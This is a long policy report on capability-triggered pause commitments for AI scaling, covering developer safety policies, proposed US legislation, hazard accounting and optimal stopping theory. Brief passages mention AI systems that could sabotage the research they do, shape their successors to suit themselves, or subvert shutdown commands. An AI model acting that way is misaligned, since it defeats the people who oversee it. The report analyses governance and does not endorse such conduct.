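# Capability-Triggered Pause Commitments for AI Scaling: Are They Optimal or Only Convenient?

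## What is a capability-triggered pause commitment, and what would make one optimal?

A capability-triggered pause commitment is a promise to stop building stronger AI models once a measure of their capability crosses a stated level, and to resume once a stated condition is met. One company can make the promise alone, several can make it together, or a government can write it into law. It is a type of if-then commitment. The Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) describes the general rule as follows: if a model has capability X, protections Y must be in place, and where necessary the developer delays release or further development until they are. Its worked example is a model that can guide a novice through making a chemical or biological weapon. By 2024, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had all published similar policies.

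### Scaling, frontier developers and three kinds of pause

Scaling here means making successive models more capable, whether by using more compute (chips, and the data centres and electricity that run them) or by finding better training methods. A frontier developer is a company whose best models are at or near the highest capability yet reached. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, the economist Gan (2026) describes three ways such a company uses its compute: serving customers, capability research and safety research. All three compete for the same chips. The models also do some of the research, so each stronger model speeds up work on the next.

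A company can pause training, internal use, or release. Pausing training stops it from making a stronger model. Pausing internal use lets it finish the model but not use it for research on the model's successors. Pausing release only keeps the model from customers, and the company may still train it and use it in-house.

The effects differ a good deal. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed that a much stronger model should wait 60 to 90 days before it helps to build the next one. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, put a 60-day wait into a published forecasting model and found that it postponed superintelligence by about four months. During the wait, research continues with the best model already in internal use, which is only slightly behind. Stopping only training can achieve even less. Using the same group's modelling,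 Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimated that delaying a large training run by six weeks while research continued would delay dangerous capabilities by a median of two or three days, though he thought this slightly too low. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, attributes this to a "software overhang", in which better methods accumulate unused during the pause and are applied all at once when training resumes. Both estimates depend on one family of models, so the exact numbers of days deserve little trust, but the mechanism is plausible without them. A serious pause has to stop capability research as well as training, and from here on "pause" without a qualifier means that stronger version.

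Pausing is also narrower than "pacing", the word now common in policy debate. *How to pace the US frontier*, by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, defines pacing as moderating when AIs above a given capability level arrive, and a temporary pause is one of its four options. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls pausing "both infeasible and undesirable" but still argues for slowing down.

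### The six parts of a commitment

Any such promise has six parts, and a promise that leaves one unspecified is hard to evaluate. The table breaks down two examples, the weapons case above and the "common limits" that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed in November 2026. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes his proposal at length.

| Part | Weapons advice (Carnegie Endowment) | "Common limits" (Pachocki, in Davidmanheim) |
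|---|---|---|
| Capability measure | Tests of how well a model can advise an attacker | Perplexity and other measurements |
| Trigger level | A substantial chance that the attacker succeeds, less a safety buffer | Open; Pachocki expects new capabilities at a log-perplexity of roughly 0.68 to 0.70 |
| Action | No release or even storage of the model; probably a halt to development as the level comes near | No development past the limit |
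| Release condition | Determined users reliably fail to extract the advice, and thieves are very unlikely to obtain the model | A concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour |
| Whom it binds | Any company that adopts it, or all those under a regulator | Frontier developers, through an industry standard |
| Who may revise it | Open | Open |

The first problem is the capability measure. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, so a lower figure means a better model. Davidmanheim notes that Anthropic's models split each word into more pieces than OpenAI's do, which lowers their perplexity per piece. A comparison that didn't correct for this would place them closer to any fixed threshold. Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), also points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that perplexity describes a model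 before reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, in which it learns skills such as writing code and solving science problems. Perplexity would therefore not reflect capability gained at that stage.

Training compute is easier to count, but the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Issue Brief on Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) describes it as at best a first filter, because better algorithms may produce dangerous systems from less compute. The brief treats limits on estimated risk, stated as a likelihood and a size of harm, as a separate type of threshold. Such a limit is a risk ceiling, which caps danger directly instead of capping capabilities that tend to go with it, as a capability trigger does.

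The trigger can be set below the capability level at which the danger begins. Most practical tests use easier tasks than the real one, so failing them is evidence that a model is safe, but passing them is only weak evidence that it is dangerous. The Carnegie Endowment primer therefore allows for a buffer, so that the pause starts when tests suggest the dangerous capability is near.

The last part, the right to revise, is easy to overlook. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by the evaluation organisation METR, lists twelve company policies with a provision for updates. Some such provision is sensible, since the tests are new and will improve. It also lets a company move the trigger level as a model approaches it, or drop the promise altogether, as Anthropic did with its pause pledge in February 2026.

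### What "optimal" could mean

Whether a rule is optimal depends on the objective, the set of allowed policies, and the information a policy can use. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, specifies all three for one example. A regulator chooses how a laboratory divides its compute to minimise the total danger of catastrophe, subject to a cap on the services customers lose and a deadline for every capability milestone. The policy writer Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, has a different objective, wanting slower progress mainly so that institutions and cyberdefenders can keep up. A rule that serves this aim well could do poorly on Gan's objective.

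Even with the problem fully stated, "optimal" can make three different claims.

- **Best of all policies.** No rule that uses the available information has a higher expected value.
- **Best within a class.** No other rule of the same form does better. A policy class is a family of such rules, for example all those that read "stop at level x".
- **Best in the worst case.** No other rule has a better outcome under the least favourable facts that remain possible.

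An invented example shows how much these can differ. Suppose there is a 90 percent chance that danger begins late in capability growth and a 10 percent chance that it begins early. Three rules are available, and the numbers give the value of each outcome.

| Rule | Danger begins late (90%) | Danger begins early (10%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop at a low level | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Stop at a high level | 12 | −20 | 8.8 |
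| Stop at the low level, pay 1 for a test, go on to the high level only if danger begins late | 11 | 4 | 10.3 |

The rule with the test has the best average outcome, and the high stopping level has the better average of the two rules without it. The low level has the best worst case, at 5, compared with 4 for the rule with the test and −20 for the high level. Each of the three rules is therefore "optimal" in one sense. Which rule has the best average also depends on the available information and the objective. If the test were unavailable, the high level would be best, but if the catastrophe were also ten times as bad, the high level's average would fall to −9.2, below the low level's.

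In Gan's baseline, spending more on safety early, at customers' expense, cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 51 percent. That is within one percentage point of the best rule tested that also cuts capability research, though an untested rule might do better than all of those tested. The other Gan paper uses a worst-case standard, under which a promise counts as a guarantee only if it holds at every level of safety-research productivity that the regulator cannot rule out. Such a guarantee is useful when nobody can put sensible probabilities on the facts, but it may give up a lot in the more likely cases.

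### What makes a trigger convenient

The practical case for triggers is strong and has little to do with expected value. The Carnegie Endowment primer points out that people who think a dangerous capability is a year away can sign the same if-then commitment as people who think it will never come, because the second group expects to do little beyond the testing. A stated trigger also gives test designers a specific capability to test for, and lets a company plan to have its protections ready by the date it expects to need them.

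Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, describes the ideal alternative as a competent team deciding at every moment how much AI research, and of what type, is good to do, but adds that this "isn't feasible to agree on or legislate". The AI Futures Project similarly notes that rules based on capability or compute are appealing because these measures are "quantitative and verifiable", but that the pace of progress is an imperfect proxy for the risk people want to reduce.

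Two of the virtues, ease of agreement and ease of checking, are weaker than they look. Agreement is easy partly because a trigger set above today's models' capabilities requires no sacrifice today, and Westover argues that this makes a company's promise to stop later hard to believe. Checking takes more than reading a test score, because someone also has to verify that the pause is happening. Lifland observes that a company can evade almost any such regime by doing the forbidden work on compute that auditors do not see.

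Convenience can still affect which rule is optimal. If nobody can write, check or enforce the ideal rule, it arguably should not count as an allowed policy, and a trigger might be the best of the policies that remain. But this has to be shown, because other simple rules also remain, such as a fixed cap on the share of compute that goes to research, and being easy to check does not make a trigger better than those rules.

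### Hazard, and what slowing down does to it

Comparing rules requires a measure of danger over time. One such measure is hazard, the rate at which catastrophe arrives, given that it has not happened yet. A hazard of 1 percent a month adds up to 0.12 over a year, so the probability of catastrophe within the year is 1 − exp(−0.12), or about 11 percent. This is slightly less than 12 percent because a catastrophe of this kind can happen only once. The AI Futures Project uses 1 percent a month for each company as its example of a limit that a government might set.

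Hazard has two sources, a distinction that Gan takes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. State hazard comes from having a model of a given capability in existence or use, and accrues with time. Step hazard comes from advancing to a stronger model whose properties nobody knows yet, and accrues with capability gained. Write F for capability, h(F) for the state hazard per month at that level, and k(F) for the step hazard per unit of capability. Leaving aside anything that safety research contributes, the hazard at a given moment is

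h(F) + k(F) × (speed of capability growth).

Adding this up over a whole climb from one capability level to another gives

total hazard = ∫ h(F) / speed dF + ∫ k(F) dF.

Speed appears only in the first term. Halving it doubles the months spent at every level, which doubles the total state hazard. The second term does not change, because the developer still takes the same steps. To use invented numbers, if the climb lasts 12 months, with a state hazard of 0.01 a month and a step hazard of 0.10 for the whole distance, the total hazard is 0.22, which means a 20 percent chance of catastrophe. At half the speed, the total hazard is 0.34 and the chance of catastrophe is 29 percent.

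On this accounting, slowing down makes things worse, but the accounting leaves out safety knowledge, the methods and findings that lower the hazard of current and later models. Extra months are worth their added state hazard only if they produce enough of this knowledge. The same is true of a full pause, which prevents step hazard while it lasts but leaves the models already in use producing state hazard. A pause in release keeps a new model from the public but does not reduce the step hazard of having trained it.

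The main question is whether a capability trigger is the best rule in any of the three senses, or only an easy one to state, check and agree on. This report starts with existing commitments and optimal stopping, the mathematics of choosing when to end a process. It then considers safety progress, unknown danger levels and rival rules. Finally, it covers the practical problems of computing a trigger level, allowing for measurement error and delay, and getting anyone to keep the commitment once the trigger is reached.

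## What have developers and lawmakers promised or proposed?

Anthropic published the first company policy of this type, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta followed with their own frameworks. In May 2024, sixteen companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. The company policies and the Seoul commitments are all voluntary.

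Proposals for binding rules came in 2026. In August the AI Futures Project drafted four options for the US government. In September Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar put forward a bill, which Sanders's office summarises in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. At the end of November Amodei outlined principles for federal legislation. None of these proposals had become law by early December.

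Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) has been in force since 8 July, and Anthropic (2026) still listed it as the latest version on 2 December. The entries for OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta describe the 2025 versions of their policies, which the companies may have revised since.

| Text and type | Capability measure | Trigger level | Action | Release condition | Whom it binds | Who may revise it |
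|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 to February 2026: capability trigger | Tests for dangerous capabilities | A capability threshold, if the matching safeguards are missing | No training or deployment | Safeguards in place | Anthropic | Its board |
| Anthropic, version 3.4: capability trigger that depends on competitors | Pace of AI progress; ability to replace research staff | AI doubles the pace, or could replace all researchers | Delay, in two competitive situations | A strong case that risk is contained, or loss of the lead | Anthropic | Its board |
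| OpenAI, 2025: capability trigger | Tests in three risk areas | "High" or "Critical" capability | High: no release without safeguards. Critical: limits on development too | Adequate safeguards | OpenAI | OpenAI |
| Google DeepMind, 2025: capability trigger | Early-warning tests | A "critical capability level" | Tighter security; review before release and some internal use | Manageable risk | Google | Google |
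| Meta, 2025: between trigger and risk ceiling | Ability to enable specified catastrophes | "High" or "Critical" risk | High: no release. Critical: development stops | Mitigations that lower the risk | Meta | Meta |
| Seoul commitments, 2024: risk ceiling | Each company's choice | Risk that the company has defined as intolerable | No development or deployment | Mitigations that keep risk below the threshold | Signatories | Each signatory |
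| AI Futures Project, option 3: speed limit | Months since a model finished training | Perhaps 9 months | No use of newer models for AI research | Time passes | US companies | Government |
| AI Futures Project, option 4: risk ceiling | Third-party risk assessments | For example, 1% existential risk a month | Open | Risk back under the limit | US companies | Government |
| Amodei, waiting period: speed limit | Open | "Significantly greater capabilities" | New model may not help improve later ones | 60 to 90 days pass, or more if an agency decides | Frontier developers | An agency |
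| Amodei, training pauses: type depends on the agency's test | Open | Open | No training or deployment | Matching safeguards exist | Frontier developers | An agency |
| Ban Act, permanent ban: hard quota | Cognitive performance; ability to disempower humanity | Human level across many domains | No development or deployment | None | Any person or entity | Congress |
| Ban Act, temporary pause: no capability trigger | None | The law takes effect | Advanced AI development stops | A new agency has rules and reviews running | AI developers | Congress |

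### Anthropic's pause pledge, 2023 to 2026

Anthropic's original policy drew on biosafety levels, the graded containment rules for laboratories that handle pathogens. Each AI Safety Level (ASL) required a set of controls, and stronger models needed a higher level. If Anthropic scaled its models faster than it could put the required controls in place, it would temporarily stop training more powerful ones. This was a complete capability trigger, with a threshold, a pause, and a condition for resuming.

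In October 2024 Anthropic kept its promise not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards, but changed how it would decide whether a model had reached a capability threshold. It stopped naming the tests in advance and instead required its staff to make an affirmative case that a model was still far enough from each threshold, so doubt about the model counted in favour of stronger safeguards. Anthropic also stopped automatically applying the higher safety standard to models that reached one threshold, the ability to copy themselves and adapt without human help. Reaching it now prompted only further testing and faster preparation, because Anthropic no longer thought the capability dangerous enough at that level to need the higher standard.

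A developer can also change the required safeguards without changing the trigger. On 14 May 2025, Anthropic removed sophisticated insiders from the list of attackers that its ASL-3 security had to withstand. Eight days later it released Claude Opus 4, the first model for which it activated ASL-3 protections. Anthropic argued that the weapons threat at this level involves large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and that a universal jailbreak, a trick that defeats a model's safeguards across the board, is more likely to lead to this than theft. That argument may well be right, but a company about to release a model is not the ideal judge of whether its own security standard is too strict.

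By early 2026 Anthropic's tests no longer showed clearly whether a model had crossed its thresholds for AI research. The March 2025 version of its policy set two such thresholds, one for fully automating entry-level research work and a higher one for dramatically accelerating progress. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic (2026) determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the lower one, but conceded that ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and relied on more subjective judgments than it would like. It replaced the whole policy two weeks later.

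### What Anthropic still promises

Version 3 separates Anthropic's own plans from its recommendations for the industry. For example, it recommends that once models can automate AI research, a developer should make a strong argument that not even a team backed by a leading state could use or steal them to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic does not commit to following these recommendations alone, arguing that if one developer paused by itself, the least careful developers could set the pace.

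An appendix holds what is left of the pause. It applies to "highly capable" models, meaning those past the threshold for automated AI research, and obliges Anthropic to delay development and deployment in two situations:

- **Anthropic is ahead.** It has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. The delay lasts until Anthropic can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
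- **Competitors are careful.** It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. Anthropic then delays until its own protections are at least as good.

This leaves out a close race in which at least one competitor is careless, or in which Anthropic can't tell whether any are. The second case is arguably the most likely of all. Anthropic writes that it would "strongly consider" pausing in cases that the appendix does not cover, but it has no duty to. Under the 2024 text, doubt about a model was a reason for Anthropic to strengthen its safeguards, whereas doubt about competitors now frees it from the duty to delay. And if Anthropic does pause while ahead, the pause can end because a competitor catches up, without any gain in safety.

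Anthropic meets the threshold if its models could replace all of its research scientists and research engineers at a cost within a factor of five, or if AI doubles the pace of progress. In the policy's example of doubling, a normal year triples both compute and algorithmic efficiency, so effective scale grows 9-fold. A year at double the pace fits in two such years of progress, so effective scale grows 81-fold (9 × 9). Progress must be twice as fast as both the pace Anthropic would expect if AI contributed little to research and the fastest pace it has sustained over at least three model generations while AI contributed little. It must also be plausible that automation accounts for much of the doubling.

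This second route depends on how fast capability is rising, whereas a rule such as "stop at level x" depends on how high it is. The difference matters if other sources of progress declined and AI tools made up the shortfall, so that the overall pace stayed constant. Anthropic decided in July 2026 that it would not count the threshold as met by this route in that case, even if AI were responsible for most of the progress, because the trend might continue instead of accelerating. That makes sense for a threshold meant to catch runaway self-improvement. It is less reassuring if the worry is that models doing most of the research could sabotage it, although Anthropic has a separate threshold for misaligned systems in high-stakes settings.

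Outside the two competitive situations, crossing the threshold mostly leads to work and disclosure. Anthropic plans ambitious security research, central logs of all critical development activity that AI checks for problems, and systematic tests of its models' tendencies. It describes the goals in its safety roadmap as public goals, not hard commitments. Some procedural duties are firmer. An outside reviewer must examine any risk report on highly capable models if the public version has significant redactions. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the board, must approve a risk report if Anthropic's case for going ahead relies heavily on the risk that other developers already impose. Version 3.4 works more like a cost-benefit review every three to six months than like a trigger.

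### Release limits and development limits

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two capability levels in each of three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model with High capability needs safeguards before release, and one with Critical capability also needs them during development. OpenAI promises to halt further development of a Critical model until it has specified safeguards that would be adequate, so only this level can stop a training run. OpenAI also reserves the right to lower its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk model without comparable protection, provided it announces the change and stays more protective than that competitor.

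Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) mostly sets requirements for security and release. When a model reaches a critical capability level, the company strengthens the model's protection against theft and reviews the safety case before an external launch. For models that could accelerate AI research, the company also does this review before large-scale internal use. This is stricter than limiting only release, but it still allows the company to finish training.

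Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* (2025) has the most direct commitments of the three. Meta will not release a model at its High level and will stop development at its Critical level. It bases these levels on catastrophic scenarios instead of test scores, which brings them close to a risk ceiling. But a model reaches the Critical level only if it would *uniquely* enable one of these scenarios. If a competitor's model already provides the same help, Meta's next model might never meet this condition, however dangerous the two are together.

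The Seoul commitments, which set a risk ceiling, are stronger on paper than any of these. Each signatory promises to define thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if it cannot keep the risks below them. But each company decides how strict its promise is, because it sets its own thresholds, chooses its own measure and judges its own compliance.

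It also fits poorly with Anthropic's current policy, which includes a procedure for going ahead when industry-wide risk is high in absolute terms but Anthropic's own models add relatively little to it. The two are consistent only if "intolerable" means the risk that one company adds, and a company that agrees to a limit on that basis is not promising that total risk will stay tolerable.

### Four options from the AI Futures Project

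The AI Futures Project recommends starting with the simplest measure and moving to better but harder ones. The first is a temporary pause on improving frontier models, including those that companies use only in-house. A government could enforce the pause by requiring companies to use all their compute to serve customers. The pause has no built-in trigger; the government would choose when to start it. The Project treats it as a stopgap until rules for resuming training are ready.

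The second option is a set of compute quotas. Companies would have to devote, for example, at least 70 percent of their compute to outside customers and at least 25 percent to safety research, leaving at most 5 percent for everything else. Auditors would check that companies publish the code and results from the safety share, with limited exceptions, and would not have to decide whether an experiment counts as safety or capability research. The publication requirement would discourage companies from passing off commercially valuable work as safety research. The government would also measure capabilities, but only to adjust the quotas as it learned how well they were working.

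Under the third option, companies could use only older models for AI research, perhaps those that finished training at least nine months earlier. The Project presents this as a rising cap on the capability of the models that do the research. In practice, it would limit the speed of AI progress. It would also delay the point at which AI systems can sabotage the research or shape their successors to suit themselves. A government would choose either this option or the quotas, not both.

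The fourth option is a true risk ceiling, which the Project regards as ideal if a government can run it well. Third-party assessors would estimate each company's risk, and the law might require that "companies must incur less than 1% existential risk per month". The wording doesn't specify whether the limit applies to each company or to all of them together. A limit on the whole industry would allow the 11 percent chance of catastrophe over a year calculated earlier. If five companies each run at the limit and their risks are independent, the combined hazard is 5 percent a month, or 0.60 over the year, which gives a 45 percent chance of catastrophe.

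Companies can satisfy a risk ceiling by becoming safer, which gives it a clear advantage over a capability trigger. In the Project's example, companies would have a reason to agree on safer algorithms even if these were ten times less efficient, and they could keep advancing wherever the safety case was strong. But nobody can measure existential risk directly, so estimates of it are subjective. The Project warns that this makes the option less robust than the others if the government is incompetent or acts in bad faith.

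### Amodei's waiting period and training pauses

Amodei's waiting period of 60 to 90 days would apply to any frontier model "with significantly greater capabilities", and a qualified agency could lengthen it substantially. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) quotes this passage alongside Anthropic's voluntary version, which lasts 14 days and covers only research aimed at improving later models. Customers and Anthropic's safety researchers could still use the model during those 14 days. The voluntary wait could grow over time, according to *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (The Straits Times, 2026).

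Amodei calls this a speed limit, but it limits speed only indirectly. A strict speed limit would cap how much capability may rise in a given period. A 60-day wait allows the newest model to help build its successor at most six times a year, and a 90-day wait at most four times, but neither limits how large each advance may be. The word "significantly" might also allow a developer to avoid the wait by making many small advances, none significant on its own.

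Häggström argues that the voluntary 14-day wait is far too short. If there are six more generations of models before Anthropic loses the ability to stop its AI, and no progress happens during the waits, six waits would delay that loss by 84 days. He considers both assumptions generous, so by his reasoning the true delay would be shorter.

Amodei's last principle comes closer to an if-then commitment. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) describes two options he is open to. The government could limit the compute companies use for AI research, or block the training and deployment of new models until developers have matching safeguards. He prefers the second because it rewards companies for building safer technology. A federal centre, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, could decide when a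 pause is warranted.

That seems at odds with his view that pausing AI development is infeasible and undesirable, though he may mean only that he opposes a general halt. Without a stated measure or trigger level, the power to block training could become a capability trigger, a risk ceiling, or a series of case-by-case judgments. He would also let states go further than federal law in most areas, according to a passage that Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*.

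### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

The bill combines a permanent ban with a temporary pause. The ban covers any system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. It also covers systems that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The ban is a hard quota, meaning an absolute cap with no release condition. Violators would face up to 20 years in prison, and companies would face a "corporate death penalty", presumably dissolution.

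It is unclear where the cap lies, because the sponsors do not specify in their summary whether "human" means a typical person or an expert, or how many domains make a broad range. Amodei writes that AI is already surpassing human capabilities "in domain after domain", so a court could plausibly find that some current models exceed the cap.

The bill also sets yes-or-no triggers for specific dangerous capabilities that might appear before full superintelligence. The news site Common Dreams reports that the bill would prohibit programs able to subvert shutdown commands. The sponsors' summary describes a milder rule, in which a new federal agency would supervise the removal of such abilities, along with the ability to conduct unauthorised cyberattacks. An outright prohibition would extend the hard quota to systems short of superintelligence, while supervised removal would give the developer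 a way to continue.

The temporary pause would stop advanced AI development, regardless of any capability measure, until the new agency was running and had set rules and review processes. The condition for lifting it is unusually easy to check, since anyone can see whether an agency exists and has published rules. Meeting that condition would not show whether the rules would make the next model safe.

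### Has a published trigger ever stopped a training run?

There is no public evidence that a capability-triggered commitment has led a developer to pause. When the ASL-3 threshold became relevant in May 2025, Anthropic had the protections ready, released the model with them, and continued training.

The newsletter article *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a securities filing of 10 November 2026 in which Anthropic states that it has met its threshold for automated AI research. Anthropic based this conclusion on its overall rate of progress and on what it expects from future models. A day earlier, it had judged, with some uncertainty, that its newest released model did not meet the threshold.

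Outside evaluators had already judged it plausible, in METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), that models in use on 15 July had crossed the line. Zinner reports that, by the evaluators' calculation, Anthropic's private figures implied that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.97, just short of the policy's threshold of 2, and that most of the researchers involved leaned towards "not yet". Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, read METR's wider study as showing that Anthropic had already crossed the line. She works at METR but took no part in the study.

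Anthropic slowed down that month, but reports differ on what it delayed. *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026) describes a delay of at least six weeks in pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for the company's next model. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) also reports a training delay. CyberScoop reports that the six-week delay was to public release, and *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) also describes a pause in release. These accounts probably describe separate measures, since Amodei also mentions limits on internal use of a frontier model.

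None of this coverage links the delay to the threshold. Amodei said the release was paused because the filters against misuse were not yet good enough, and that the six-week pause could last longer "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January". The pause is therefore voluntary, and Anthropic judges for itself whether the condition for release has been met. The company could have done the same without a written policy.

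The March 2025 version would have been much harder to set aside. It treated dramatic acceleration of AI progress as a threshold with its own required safeguards, and Anthropic promised not to train or deploy a model past that threshold until the safeguards were in place. By November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy would decide what to do after a similar finding, unless one of the two competitive situations applied.

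## When does the theory of optimal stopping give a threshold rule?

Most existing pause commitments are threshold rules, under which a company changes what it does when one quantity crosses a fixed value. The decision then can't also depend on the date, the company's safety research or its competitors. Optimal stopping theory identifies the problems in which a threshold rule is still optimal despite this restriction.

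The theory grew out of the statistical problem of deciding when an experimenter has collected enough data. Thomas Ferguson's course text *Optimal Stopping and Applications* traces it to Abraham Wald's work in the 1940s. Snell extended it to problems with no statistical element in 1952, and Chow, Robbins and Siegmund summarised the field in their 1971 book *Great Expectations*.

### States, values and the Bellman equation

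In a stopping problem, the decision-maker sees a sequence of observations and knows their probabilities in advance. After each observation, the decision-maker can stop and take a stated reward or go on to the next. For a frontier developer, an observation might be a new model with its test results, and the reward would be the value of a world in which development ends there. Nobody knows those probabilities for AI, so the theory describes a better-informed developer than any real one.

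In principle, the best choice could depend on the whole history of observations, which makes most problems infeasible to compute. Twenty observations with ten possible values each give 10²⁰ histories to plan for. To avoid this, we look for a *state*, a short summary of the past that contains everything relevant to the future. The position on a chessboard is nearly a state, because it hardly matters how the pieces got there.

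Write f(s) for the value of stopping in state s, and V(s) for the value of being in state s and making the best decisions from then on. The two are linked by the Bellman equation:

V(s) = max { f(s), E[V(s′)] }

Here s′ is the next state, and E is the average over its possible values. The best decision is whichever option has the higher expected value, stopping now or continuing and deciding well later. Cox's lecture notes *Optimal Stopping and Applications* (2019) divide the states into a stopping set, where V equals f, and a continuation set, where V is greater than f. A threshold rule is optimal when the stopping set contains every state at or above some number and no state below it.

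V appears on both sides of the equation, but if there is a last stage, one can solve it backwards. At the last stage the decision-maker has to stop, so V equals f. That gives the value of continuing at the stage before, which determines V there, and so on back to the start.

### Looking one step ahead

The developer can often use a shortcut called the one-step look-ahead rule. Under this rule, it continues as long as taking exactly one more step and then stopping has a higher expected value than stopping now.

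Take an invented climb. Stopping at capability level n is worth 10 + n, and a catastrophe is worth 0. The step from level n to level n + 1 is fatal with probability (n + 1) percent, so the risk is 1 percent for the first step, 2 percent for the next, and so on. One more step is worthwhile if

(1 − (n + 1)/100) × (11 + n) > 10 + n,

which simplifies to

(n + 1)/100 < 1/(11 + n).

The left side is the risk of the step. The right side is the gain from the step, which is 1, divided by everything the developer would have after it and could lose by taking it.

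| Level | Stop now | Risk of next step | One more step, then stop | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 1% | 10.89 | +0.89 |
| 2 | 12 | 3% | 12.61 | +0.61 |
| 4 | 14 | 5% | 14.25 | +0.25 |
| 5 | 15 | 6% | 15.04 | +0.04 |
| 6 | 16 | 7% | 15.81 | −0.19 |
| 7 | 17 | 8% | 16.56 | −0.44 |
| 8 | 18 | 9% | 17.29 | −0.71 |

The developer stops at level 6. From level 0, a plan to stop at level 6 has an expected value of 12.91, compared with 12.87 for level 5 and 12.76 for level 7.

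This plan also carries a 19 percent chance of catastrophe on the way up. It is optimal only because a catastrophe in this example is 10 points worse than never starting. If a catastrophe were worth −100, the first step would have an expected value of 9.89, less than the 10 from never starting, so the developer should not start.

### The monotone case

One-step look-ahead compares stopping now with stopping after one more step. If stopping later is better, continuing is right, because at least one plan that continues beats stopping now. If stopping later is worse, a longer plan might still be better, so the rule can stop too early. Ferguson's chapter *Monotone Stopping Rule Problems* gives an example with rewards of 1, 0 and 2 at successive stages. A decision-maker who looks only one step ahead sees the reward fall from 1 to 0 and stops, missing the 2.

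Chow and Robbins identified the case in which this cannot happen. A problem is *monotone* if, once the one-step comparison favours stopping, it does so at every later stage, whatever happens in between. The climb is monotone because, as the level rises, the next step becomes riskier and its gain shrinks as a share of what the developer could lose.

Working backward from the top level shows why the one-step rule is then optimal. The step from level 99 to level 100 is certain to be fatal, so level 99 is effectively the last. At level 98 only one useful step remains, and stopping is better than taking it. Arriving at level 98 is therefore worth exactly what stopping there is worth. So at level 97 the best way to continue is to take one step and stop, which is worse than stopping at once by the one-step comparison. The same argument applies at each lower level down to level 6. Below level 6,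 taking one more step is better than stopping, so the optimal rule is to continue below level 6 and stop at level 6 or above, which is a threshold rule.

A problem with no last stage needs an extra condition, roughly that the distant future does not matter too much. In one of Ferguson's counterexamples, the rewards for stopping are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, but the reward for never stopping is 2. Comparing stopping now with stopping one step later always favours stopping now, even though never stopping is optimal.

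A threshold can be optimal even if the danger doesn't rise. In the burglar problem, a burglar keeps his earnings until he is caught, and then loses everything. His chance of being caught is the same each time, but he has more to lose as his earnings grow. If he gets away with each burglary with probability β, and his average haul is μ, he should retire once his total reaches βμ/(1 − β). With a 5 percent chance of being caught each time and an average haul of 1, that total is 19.

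The two examples are cases of one condition. Write v(n) for the value of stopping at level n, c for the value of a catastrophe, and p for the risk of the next step. One more step is worthwhile when

p < [v(n + 1) − v(n)] / [v(n + 1) − c].

The problem is monotone if p, once above the right-hand side, stays above it. When a catastrophe is so bad that ordinary gains barely change the denominator, this depends on whether the risk of each step grows faster than its benefit. Rising risk alone is not enough, because if the risk doubles at each level but the benefit triples, the case for continuing gets stronger.

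### The form of the rule and the level

A threshold can be optimal even when the problem isn't monotone. Suppose a house seller receives random offers spread evenly between 0 and 1, pays 0.02 to see each one, and cannot return to an offer after refusing it. The problem is not monotone because a poor offer can follow a good one, which switches the one-step comparison from stopping to continuing. But by the solution in *Applications. Markov Models*, another of Ferguson's chapters, the seller should still use a threshold and accept the first offer of at least 0.80. The one-step rule also gives a threshold, but a much worse one, since the seller would accept any offer above 0.48.

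Showing that a threshold is the right kind of rule is therefore separate from finding the right level, and economists have often done only the second. In their models, the state usually moves continuously and at random, as the price of a product might. Cox's notes follow the standard text on this version, by Peskir and Shiryaev. Solving the problem means finding the boundary between the continuation set and the stopping set. At the boundary, the value of waiting equals the value of stopping (value matching), and in well-behaved problems the two value functions also have the same slope there (smooth pasting).

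Dixit and Pindyck made this method standard for investment decisions in a 1994 book. Suppose a firm can pay a cost I for a project whose value y moves at random. The value of waiting is proportional to y^β, where β is a number above 1 that depends on growth, volatility and the interest rate. The best trigger is the value of y that maximises (y − I)/y^β, which is

y* = β × I / (β − 1).

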